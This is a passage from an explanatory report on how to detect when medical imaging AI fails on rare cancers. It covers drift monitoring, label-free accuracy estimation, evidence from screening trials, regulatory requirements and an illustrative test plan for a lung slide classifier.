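If a new scanner shifts a feature by half a standard deviation in every patient, the average also shifts by half a standard deviation. A rare tumour type may differ by three standard deviations, but if its share of patients rises by half a percentage point, the average shifts by only 0.005 × 3, or 0.015 standard deviations.

| Change | Share of patients affected | Difference in those patients | Change in the average | Cases needed |
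|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 31 |
| More of a rare type | 0.5% | 3 | 0.015 | about 35,000 |

The formula assumes that the hospital knows the reference average exactly. If the hospital has to estimate that average from an equally large sample, it needs about twice as many cases in each group. Even with an exact average, a hospital that diagnoses 1,000 lung cancers a year would take 35 years to detect the change, and would see about 175 additional patients with the rare type in that time.

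MMD and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can respond to more than the average, so they may need fewer cases than this. But Kore and colleagues found that MMD can miss even large changes. When they added extra men to samples of 4,000 X-rays, the test reached significance only once the extra men made up 40% of the sample. With 500 X-rays it never did. The test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18–35, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

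Monitoring smaller groups reduces the dilution. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, warns that stable totals can conceal drift within subgroups. Suppose the classifier labels every case of the rare type as small cell carcinoma, which makes up 11% of lung cancers. The rare type would then be about 4% of the cases with that label. If the rare type still differed from the other cases by three standard deviations, a monitor would need about 460 cases labelled small cell, or about 4,000 lung cancers in all. That is far fewer than 35,000, but the same hospital would still take four years to see them. A detector that scores each case separately avoids the dilution but produces the false alarms described earlier.

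An alarm that signals a shift in the data doesn't identify the cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes software that classifies a detected shift as a change in prevalence, a change in the images, or both. The software has no category for a new disease, so someone would have to look at the cases to discover that one had appeared.

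### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled cases. Each relies on something staying the same since the reference period:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The average probability given to the chosen label | Answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time |
| Difference of confidences | Reference accuracy minus the fall in average confidence | Accuracy falls by as much as confidence does |
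| Average thresholded confidence | The share of new cases above a confidence threshold | The threshold at which this share equalled the accuracy in the reference period |
| Importance weighting | Reference accuracy, with more weight on the kinds of case that have become more common | The diagnoses that go with each kind of image |

For example, if a classifier was 92% accurate in the reference period and its average confidence has since fallen from 95% to 91%, the second method estimates an accuracy of 88%.

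Every method needs such an assumption. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined from new images only if the assumptions also determine which diagnoses go with those images. Suppose a system reports disease whenever an X-ray contains a shadow. In the reference period, half the patients had the disease, and shadows appeared in 90% of them and 30% of the others, so the system was 80% accurate. The share of X-rays with a shadow then rises from 60% to 78%.

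If a shadow indicates disease as often as before (a covariate shift), accuracy is now about 78%. If the disease looks the same but has become more common (a prevalence shift), 80% of patients have it and accuracy is 86%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the system has become worse or better.

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested the three confidence methods on classifiers for three chest X-ray findings. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on images from the collection used in training, and by about five points on images from elsewhere. When they changed how common a finding was, every method performed poorly. They also trained a classifier on X-rays in which an artificial mark usually accompanied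 the disease. As they added images that broke this pattern, the estimates fell, but by less than the true accuracy did.

An overall estimate, like any average, can hide poor performance on a rare class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust a model's confidence separately for each class so that they can estimate its sensitivity for each one. Across their real-world classification tests, this and other changes reduced the estimation error by 43%. But a developer would need labelled LCNECs to adjust the confidence for LCNEC, and the method covers only classes that the model already has.

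A hospital may only need to choose between models, which is an easier problem. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital without using any diagnoses from that hospital. In the best case, the rank correlation with their true performance was 0.943, meaning only two adjacent models were swapped. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the top model is good enough.

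### Why a new disease breaks the estimates

A new disease changes which diagnosis goes with an image. Suppose 30 of 1,000 slides show NUT carcinoma, and the classifier labels each one small cell carcinoma with 78.6% confidence. All 30 answers are wrong, but estimating accuracy from average confidence would give about 24 correct answers for these slides. Using average thresholded confidence would give 30 if the threshold is below 78.6%.

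Importance weighting fails differently. It gives more weight to reference cases whose features resemble those of the new cases. Here, those are small cell carcinomas that the classifier labelled correctly, so the performance estimate could even rise. If no reference case is similar, there is nothing to reweight. The version for prevalence shifts can only redistribute the new cases among the known diseases.

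More elaborate methods have the same limit. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that recalibrates a model's confidence, giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. In *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) reports that this method gave the best estimates of the model's performance in more than 900 tests on US census data, but warns that it may fail if the relationship between inputs and labels changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* counts the arrival of a new class, such as COVID-19 pneumonia, as that kind of change.

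The estimates would fall if the classifier became less confident on the new disease, but Roschewitz (2023) notes in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that softmax probabilities are a poor measure of how unfamiliar a case is.

### What later diagnoses add

A final pathology diagnosis can be a disease that the system has no label for. If a new type makes up 0.5% of the 1,000 lung cancers a hospital diagnoses each year, it should appear in about five reports a year, and the chance of at least one in the first year is over 99%. A simple check for diagnoses missing from the classifier's list would therefore find the new type decades before the test on the feature's average would.

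But pathologists can make the same mistake as the classifier. They initially misdiagnose NUT carcinoma in 78% of cases, so if that were the new type, the chance of at least one correct first report in a year would be about 67%. The monitor therefore needs to receive corrected diagnoses as well as first reports.

For software that looks for cancer on scans, pathology results come mainly from patients who had a biopsy. A patient whose cancer the software missed may not have one until symptoms appear, perhaps at another hospital. Cancer registries collect diagnoses from a whole region, so linking scans to a registry can reveal these missed cancers and their types. Complete registry data can take a year or more to arrive, which is too slow for detecting a sudden failure but still useful for rare cancers. A hospital that sees five cases a year would need about 12 years to collect the 59 cases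 that can show a miss rate below 5%, but 12 similar hospitals could collect them in a year by pooling their cases.

Hospitals can also use a drift test to decide which cases an expert should label first. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish new images from reference images, then checked the original model's accuracy on the images the classifier most confidently identified as new. This showed whether a shift was harmful with far fewer labels than checking every image would require. This kind of classifier performed poorly with 100 or fewer new images, so it might miss the first few cases of a rare tumour.

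Later diagnoses are useful only if they are made independently of the system. A pathologist who accepts the classifier's answer without ordering further stains will confirm its mistakes. Labels that software extracts from reports carry a similar risk, because a program written before a disease was known may record it under an older name.

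## What screening studies and systems in use have shown

Researchers usually build test sets from cancers already diagnosed. In a screening programme, they can instead run the software on everyone who attends and wait to see who turns out to have cancer.

### Missed nodules in the Stockholm lung screening pilot

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) screened 990 women aged 54 to 74 who had smoked heavily. Two radiologists read each CT scan and could see the output of AI-Rad Companion, a Siemens program that detects and measures lung nodules. On the first scan, 55 women had a nodule of at least 8 mm, which called for immediate investigation, and 152 had one of 6 to 8 mm, which called for a repeat scan.

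The software failed to detect 23 of these nodules and put another six in too low a risk class, for a sensitivity of 86%. The radiologists had counted nodules of every density, whereas the software measures only solid nodules and the solid parts of partly solid ones. Grundberg and colleagues attribute several of the 29 errors to this mismatch but do not break the errors down by nodule type. The pilot therefore cannot confirm the weakness on ground-glass nodules that earlier audits found. Under newer European criteria, which use volume instead of diameter, all 29 nodules would have counted as negative.

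By April 2025, doctors had diagnosed lung cancer in 15 of the women: 13 adenocarcinomas, one adenosquamous carcinoma and one carcinoid. The software had not missed or under-classed any of these tumours, but with only 15 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. For carcinoids, with one case, it could be as high as 95%. Another 14 women with positive scans had no diagnosis yet, mainly because their lesions were small and ground-glass, a kind the software does not look for. Some of these women may turn out to have cancers that the software missed.

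The pilot counted a lung cancer only if the woman had a positive scan, so a cancer that both radiologists and the software missed would not appear in its results.

### Cancers found between screens in the MASAI trial

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted these cancers in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

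With AI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate by more than 20%. The results ruled out an increase that large but did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives the counts by molecular type, which doctors use to choose drugs. The last two rows were calculated by subtraction.

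| Invasive interval cancers | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 89 |
| Luminal B | 23 | 30 |
| Triple-negative | 12 | 16 |
| HER2-positive and oestrogen-receptor-positive | 5 | 7 |
| Other types except luminal A | 3 | 6 |
| Luminal A or unclassified | 32 | 30 |

The whole difference came from types other than luminal A, which is generally the least aggressive. That is encouraging, but the counts are small. For triple-negative cancer, the ratio has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.6, so AI could have reduced or increased the number of these cancers by more than half.

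None of these molecular types is as rare as NUT carcinoma. Researchers choose a trial's size to measure the average effect, and even MASAI was too small to detect a change in a very rare type. If a type made up 1% of interval cancers, about one woman in each group would have it. If AI doubled the number of these cancers, the overall interval cancer rate would rise only from 1.55 to about 1.57 per 1,000.

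### Why follow-up finds misses that a reader study cannot

In a reader study, radiologists or software interpret images whose diagnoses the researchers already know. If the cancers come from screening records, a radiologist found each one at the original reading, so the set contains no cancers that radiologists missed at that stage.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one. A test that used only screen-detected cancers would have shown the improvement but not the lack of progress on interval cancers.

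Some tumours grow quickly after a clear mammogram, so not every interval cancer was missed at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. A randomised control group accounts for fast-growing tumours, because they should be about equally common in both groups.

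A slow-growing tumour missed at one screen may cause no symptoms before the next, and if the next screen finds it, it does not count as an interval cancer. MASAI followed women for about two years, so it would mostly have identified missed cancers of faster-growing types.

Follow-up can also show whether the software marked the right part of the breast. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) covered 24,427 routine screening mammograms at Johns Hopkins, using a later release of the software used in MASAI. Eighteen women had interval cancers. The software had given ten of their mammograms an intermediate or elevated risk score, but it had marked the cancer in only three of those ten and a different part of the breast in the other seven.

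The same study tested the software on women whose breasts look unusual because of earlier surgery or a metal clip left after a biopsy. The software wrongly gave about 6% of them an elevated score, compared with 2.7% of other women. When intermediate scores also counted as positive, it flagged about 90% of the cancers in every group. However, the surgery group had only 21 cancers and the clip group had 20, so the true figure for either could be as low as 70%.

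### Whether radiologists catch what the software misses

Hospitals usually rely on a radiologist to correct the software's mistakes. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how often this works for lung cancer. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. It found that moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue did not speed up diagnosis. The researchers also followed up the patients, 558 of whom had lung cancer.

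| Software's result | Radiology report | Lung cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The software classified 55 of these patients' X-rays as normal, and radiologists also reported 33 of the 55 (60%) as normal. Of the X-rays the software classified as abnormal, radiologists reported only 11% as normal. If the software and the radiologists had made their errors independently, they would have shared about eight misses instead of 33. Patients whose cancer both missed waited almost six months for a diagnosis.

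Some of the overlap must be due to tumours that barely show on an X-ray. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly, may also contribute. The trial cannot separate the two causes because the software's results were available in both groups.

Experiments can separate them by deliberately giving readers wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or the AI missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even physicians who had been taught about AI's weaknesses. Sánchez warns that the evidence comes from single or limited studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

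The overconfidence of physicians who used RaDaR in the rare-disease trial may be a related effect.

For rare cancers, the size of automation bias could matter more than the software's miss rate. Suppose software misses 60 of 100 rare tumours, and a radiologist working alone would find 80% of those 60. If the software's "normal" result doesn't influence the radiologist, they find 48 and miss 12. If it halves their detection rate, they find 24 and miss 36.

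Long use of AI may also make doctors worse at spotting abnormalities without it. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop.

When radiologists do correct the software, their corrections hide its errors. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a nodule detector's output with the radiologists' reports for 650 routine scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The output and the report differed on 546 scans, and on 340 of these the difference involved a nodule that the study classed as important enough to affect care. A senior radiologist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two cases.

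The figure of 340 is probably too high. Two of the study's published examples of important nodules measure 4 mm and 2 mm, although its threshold for solid nodules was 6 mm. The reviewer could also see the original reports, which may have encouraged the reviewer to agree with them. Even so, the patients in most of these cases received a report that the reviewer considered correct, so their outcomes would not reveal the software's errors. A trial such as MASAI similarly measures radiologists and software together, so a hospital that wanted the software to clear scans alone could not rely on its result.

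### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model performed worse in outside researchers' tests than in Epic's own. One evaluation that Sánchez cites found an AUC of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several other evaluations.

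Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. The order can make a model look accurate on patients whose sepsis doctors have already recognised, as a chest drain can in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Epic had also used outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

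Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time the outside results broadly matched Epic's. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

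The new version still has weaknesses that its AUC does not show:

- **Many false alarms.** With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.
- **Different thresholds.** The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.
- **Patients left out of the test.** The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. At the University of Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

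The sepsis model's AUC was higher at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is worse at predicting sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, which tends to be more complex. They did not report results separately for the two kinds of sepsis, so each health system's AUC may hide a difference between them.

### What approval documents disclose

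A hospital deciding whether to buy a system might look for subgroup results in the documents regulators publish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI devices it has authorised, with a summary for each. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices on the list in August 2024. About 97% had reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a new clinical study.

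| Information in the public documents | Devices |
|---|---|
| Reported a clinical study | 505 of 903 (56%) |
| Stated that there was no clinical study | 218 of 903 (24%) |
| Gave sensitivity | 183 of 505 (36%) |
| Gave information on subgroups by sex | 145 of 505 (29%) |
| Gave information on subgroups by age | 117 of 505 (23%) |

Other surveys found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic details of the test patients for 31 (4.5%) of 691 devices cleared by 2023. Reporting may have improved since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity reported in 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, though the two surveys measured slightly different things.

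Published studies only occasionally fill these gaps. According to *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, 77 of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products (14%) gave both results and patient numbers for at least one group defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any product approved in Japan, but it found results by scanner maker for three. One of them, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones.

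These figures concern patients and equipment. Windecker and colleagues did not record whether a device had results for each form of a disease, so their survey does not show how many makers disclose performance on any rare subtype. The size of the tests suggests that few makers could measure it precisely. Among the 691 devices surveyed, those that reported a number of test participants had a median of 300. Even if all 300 had lung cancer, fewer than two would be expected to have LCNEC, based on its share of lung cancers in the US registry.

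Large trials of patient outcomes are even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of all the devices but just three of the 34 with registered trials.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Once a device is on sale, regulators rely partly on reports of problems. Manufacturers must report certain problems to the FDA, and doctors can report them voluntarily. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's database of these reports (MAUDE) and safety notices from 18 European countries for the same 903 devices.

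Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%). The search found no matching report or notice for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 recalled ones. It relied on the names of devices and manufacturers, so it may have missed some reports or notices.

Devices without a clinical study were recalled more often (7.8%) than those with one (2.6%). The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. A broken part is much easier to notice than a missed tumour, so this second difference does not show that software is safer.

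The standard problem codes also describe missed diagnoses poorly. Ren and colleagues found 26 devices with a reported problem in the "output" category, which covers any result that differs from what the user expected. The category does not distinguish a wrong measurement from an overlooked cancer or identify the type of cancer. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well the FDA's system captures problems specific to AI.

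For a missed NUT carcinoma to appear in such a database, several things have to happen:

1. A doctor makes the correct diagnosis, perhaps months later at another hospital.
2. Someone goes back to the earlier scan or slide and checks what the software reported.
3. That person considers the miss a fault in the device. A detector with an advertised sensitivity of 90% should miss one cancer in ten, so a single miss may look like normal performance.
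4. The hospital or manufacturer files a report that names the tumour type.

The process never starts if the patient dies without a correct diagnosis, and there is no injury to report if a radiologist finds the tumour at once.

Even a complete set of reports would not give a miss rate, because the database does not record how many cases of the disease the software analyzed. Three reports of missed NUT carcinomas could mean that a system missed three out of three cases or three out of 300.

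## What to test before deployment

Records from deployed systems rarely show which rare tumours the software missed, so developers and hospitals need to look for these failures before deployment. Regulators and journals ask for some evidence of this testing but largely let developers choose which rare types to test.

### US guidance and rules

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what makers should submit when seeking authorisation for an AI device. It recommends that makers describe their data and break down their results by disease subtype, among other characteristics. However, makers need enough cases for a statistically firm result only in subgroups about which they make a specific claim. For other subgroups, the FDA asks for reasonable numbers of patients. A maker that makes no specific claim about LCNEC could therefore follow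 the guidance with too few LCNEC cases to measure how often its device misses them.

The draft does not specifically recommend that makers test a model on diseases for which it has no label. The closest recommendation is to test, where appropriate, how well the model performs when its inputs change in foreseeable ways.

FDA guidance isn't binding, and this document was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on a second-tier list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has now made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

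The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final but non-binding guidance, so it cannot require results by subtype or tests on unfamiliar diseases. A maker can describe planned changes in advance, and the FDA can authorise them along with the original device. For example, a maker with an authorised plan could retrain a classifier on more slides of large-cell neuroendocrine carcinoma (LCNEC) without submitting a new application each time.

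Software that helps pathologists read slides also falls under a binding regulation, the eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*. AGORA's *21 CFR § 864.3750* summarises the regulation's requirements as detailed labelling, performance tests, a software description and a risk management plan.

Some language models may be exempt from device regulation. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), certain software that supports doctors' decisions does not count as a medical device, but software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption. A model that suggests rare diseases from written notes might qualify if it met the other conditions. In January 2026, the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias from its guidance on the exemption.

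### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying many of the high-risk duties were in force by late July 2026. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI covered by EU product-safety laws, and HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* includes medical devices in this group. Existing EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

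From that date, makers will have to test such systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Their test data must be sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and their instructions must give performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. A regulator could read "specific groups" to include patients with LCNEC, but the Act does not explicitly require results by disease subtype. It requires systems to withstand errors and faults, but does not explicitly require tests on diseases absent from training.

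### Reporting standards

Medical journals use checklists to specify what a paper should report. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends an older checklist, under which papers should report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other diagnoses the remaining patients had. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Papers on these models should report results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and the checklist's example of such subgroups is social and demographic groups.

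Researchers could use either checklist to report rare subtypes in detail. But a reporting checklist doesn't require them to collect those cases, and they can follow it and still report that their test included no NUT carcinomas.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Results by disease subtype | Tests on diseases without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft, non-binding | Encouraged | Not specifically requested |
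| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, non-binding | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties for medical AI due in August 2028 | Not explicitly required | Not explicitly required |
| STARD-AI | Reporting checklist | Encouraged through details of the patients' diseases | Not required |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting checklist | Encouraged if the subtype is a key subgroup | Not required |

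### The medical algorithmic audit

The medical algorithmic audit is a procedure for finding out how a system fails and what its failures would do to patients. Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues proposed it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. In outline, an auditor works through these steps:

1. **Define the task.** State what the system is for, who will use it and on which patients.
2. **Map the sources of error.** These could include the scanner, the training data, the model and the way a doctor reads its answer.
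3. **Anticipate the consequences.** For example, a misnamed NUT carcinoma might not get the stain that identifies it.
4. **Test for errors.** The auditor looks for patterns in known mistakes, measures performance on chosen subgroups, and gives the system inputs designed to make it fail.
5. **Respond.** The developer might retrain the model or limit its use, and the hospital might add a check. They repeat the audit when the system or its use changes.

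Liu, Glocker and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for the audit. Developers know how the model works, while hospital staff know which patients the hospital treats and see the model's errors.

In another 2022 study in the same journal, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a hip-fracture detector and found more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, even though the detector's overall AUC was very high. An audit can reveal a weakness like this, but a test plan should specify how many cases to test and what error rate is acceptable.

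### A test plan for a lung slide classifier

The following plan uses an invented classifier and invented results. The classifier suggests a type for lung tumours that a pathologist has already judged malignant. It works on biopsies and surgical specimens prepared with the standard stain, but not on loose-cell samples. The pathologist still reads every slide and makes the diagnosis.

The developer and the hospital's pathologists first list every type of tumour that could reach the classifier, including those it cannot name:

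| Tumour | Has a label? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, small cell carcinoma | Yes | Name the type |
| LCNEC, carcinoid | Yes | Name the type |
| Adenosquamous carcinoma, small cell carcinoma combined with LCNEC | No | Give no answer |
| Large cell carcinoma, sarcomatoid carcinoma, SMARCA4-deficient tumour, NUT carcinoma | No | Give no answer |
| Lymphoma, cancer that has spread from another organ | No | Give no answer |

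When the classifier gives no answer, a second pathologist reviews the slide. The list shows that the classifier can handle many of the rare types correctly only by giving no answer, so accuracy on the five labels would not measure its performance on them.

### Thresholds and staff time

A stricter confidence threshold prevents more wrong answers but sends more slides for review. The hospital in this example diagnoses 2,000 lung tumours a year, or about 40 a working week. The developer chooses a threshold by running the classifier on a separate tuning set of slides. This set includes lymphomas and cancers from other organs instead of NUT carcinomas, which are scarcer and are kept for the final test.

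| Slides given no answer | Extra reviews a week | Unlabelled tumours in the tuning set given a confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 65% |
| 15% | 6 | 38% |
| 30% | 12 | 20% |

The hospital can manage six extra reviews a week, so it chooses the middle row. If it chose the last row without adding staff, pathologists would probably rush the reviews.

Before seeing the test results, the developer fixes the software version, the thresholds and the pass mark, and states what will happen to a tumour type that fails. A developer who has already seen the results may be tempted to move the pass mark. In this plan, a tumour type passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of confident wrong answers is 20% or lower. That limit is only an example, and pathologists should choose a lower one where a wrong answer would do more harm.

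The FDA draft recommends finalizing the study protocol and analysis plan in advance, even when the slides come from an archive. It also recommends keeping the test data away from the model's developers.

### Consecutive cases and an enriched set

The plan uses two test sets because no single set can measure everything. The first contains 2,000 consecutive lung tumours from four hospitals that supplied no training data. Its mix of tumours is realistic, so it can measure overall accuracy, the share of slides given no answer and the number of false alarms. It should contain about 130 large cell carcinomas, based on IARC's global share, but only about 12 LCNECs, based on the US registry share.

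The second is an enriched set, in which the developer includes more rare tumours than a hospital normally sees. Ten centres supply 500 patients: 100 with LCNEC, 100 with carcinoid, 40 with sarcomatoid carcinoma, 20 with SMARCA4-deficient tumours, 12 with NUT carcinoma and 228 with common cancers.

The common and rare cancers in the test set must come from the same laboratories, so that the classifier cannot use differences in stain to tell them apart. The set also needs the kinds of specimen that the hospital will use, including small, crushed biopsies. Testers should report results for biopsies and surgical specimens separately.

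A panel of pathologists confirms each diagnosis with protein stains and genetic tests, without seeing the classifier's answer. For NUT carcinoma, they check for the NUT protein or the gene rearrangement. This is slow, but archived diagnoses of rare tumours can be wrong.

The developer can also test changes in staining without collecting more tumours. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* describes software that makes a slide's stain lighter or darker, or changes its colours, without altering the tissue. Across the 306 bowel cancer classifiers in that study, the difference between a classifier's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The developer of the lung classifier could run this test on the LCNEC slides to see whether staining alone changes the classifier's answers.

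### Results for each type

The developer reports the number of patients of each type and how often the classifier was right, gave no answer or was confidently wrong. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) also recommends breaking results down by disease subtype and testing the rules for when the classifier gives no answer, before clinical use.

| Tumour | Patients | Correct type | No answer | Confidently wrong | 95% interval for confidently wrong |
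|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNEC | 100 | 80 | 12 | 8 | 4–15% |
| Carcinoid | 100 | 92 | 5 | 3 | 1–9% |
| Sarcomatoid carcinoma | 40 | No label | 28 | 12 | 17–47% |
| SMARCA4-deficient tumour | 20 | No label | 10 | 10 | 27–73% |
| NUT carcinoma | 12 | No label | 5 | 7 | 28–85% |

LCNEC and carcinoid pass, and the three unlabelled types fail. With only 12 NUT carcinomas, the error rate is very uncertain, but even the lower end of the interval is above the 20% limit. A small sample can therefore show that a classifier is unsafe for a type. Twelve cases would have been too few to pass even with no errors, because the interval would still reach 26%. For sarcomatoid carcinoma, the true rate could be on either side of the limit, and more cases might show which.

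Slides that the software rejects for poor quality should stay in the results. If 10 of the 12 LCNECs without an answer were rejected for this reason and the developer left them out, sensitivity for LCNEC would rise from 80% (80 of 100) to 89% (80 of 90). The FDA draft warns that a quality filter may remove slides that are difficult rather than poor, and suggests a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as an error.

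Testers also need to count patients rather than slides. Five slides from one tumour provide much less information than one slide from each of five patients, and treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

To learn more about how the classifier handles unfamiliar tumours, the developer can train a second version without any LCNEC slides and test it on the 100 LCNECs, a larger sample than the 12 NUT carcinomas. But the hospital will not use this second version, and LCNEC may be easier or harder to recognise as unfamiliar than NUT carcinoma.

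### Positive predictive value at a realistic prevalence

The classifier correctly identified 80 of the 100 LCNECs in the enriched set, for a sensitivity of 80% (95% confidence interval 71% to 87%). The sensitivity calculation uses only patients with LCNEC, so including more of them makes the estimate more precise without biasing it, provided they resemble the patients the hospital will see.

Positive predictive value also depends on how many patients have other tumours, a number the developer chooses in an enriched set. If the classifier also labels 8 of the other 400 patients as LCNEC, then 80 of its 88 LCNEC labels are correct, a positive predictive value of 91%. An ordinary hospital should expect a lower value, because a smaller share of its patients have LCNEC.

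A better estimate takes sensitivity from the enriched set and specificity from the consecutive one. In the consecutive set, the classifier labels 40 of 1,988 other tumours as LCNEC, so its specificity is 98%. The formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At the US registry share of 0.58%, this gives:

(0.80 × 0.0058) ÷ (0.80 × 0.0058 + 0.02 × 0.9942) = 0.19

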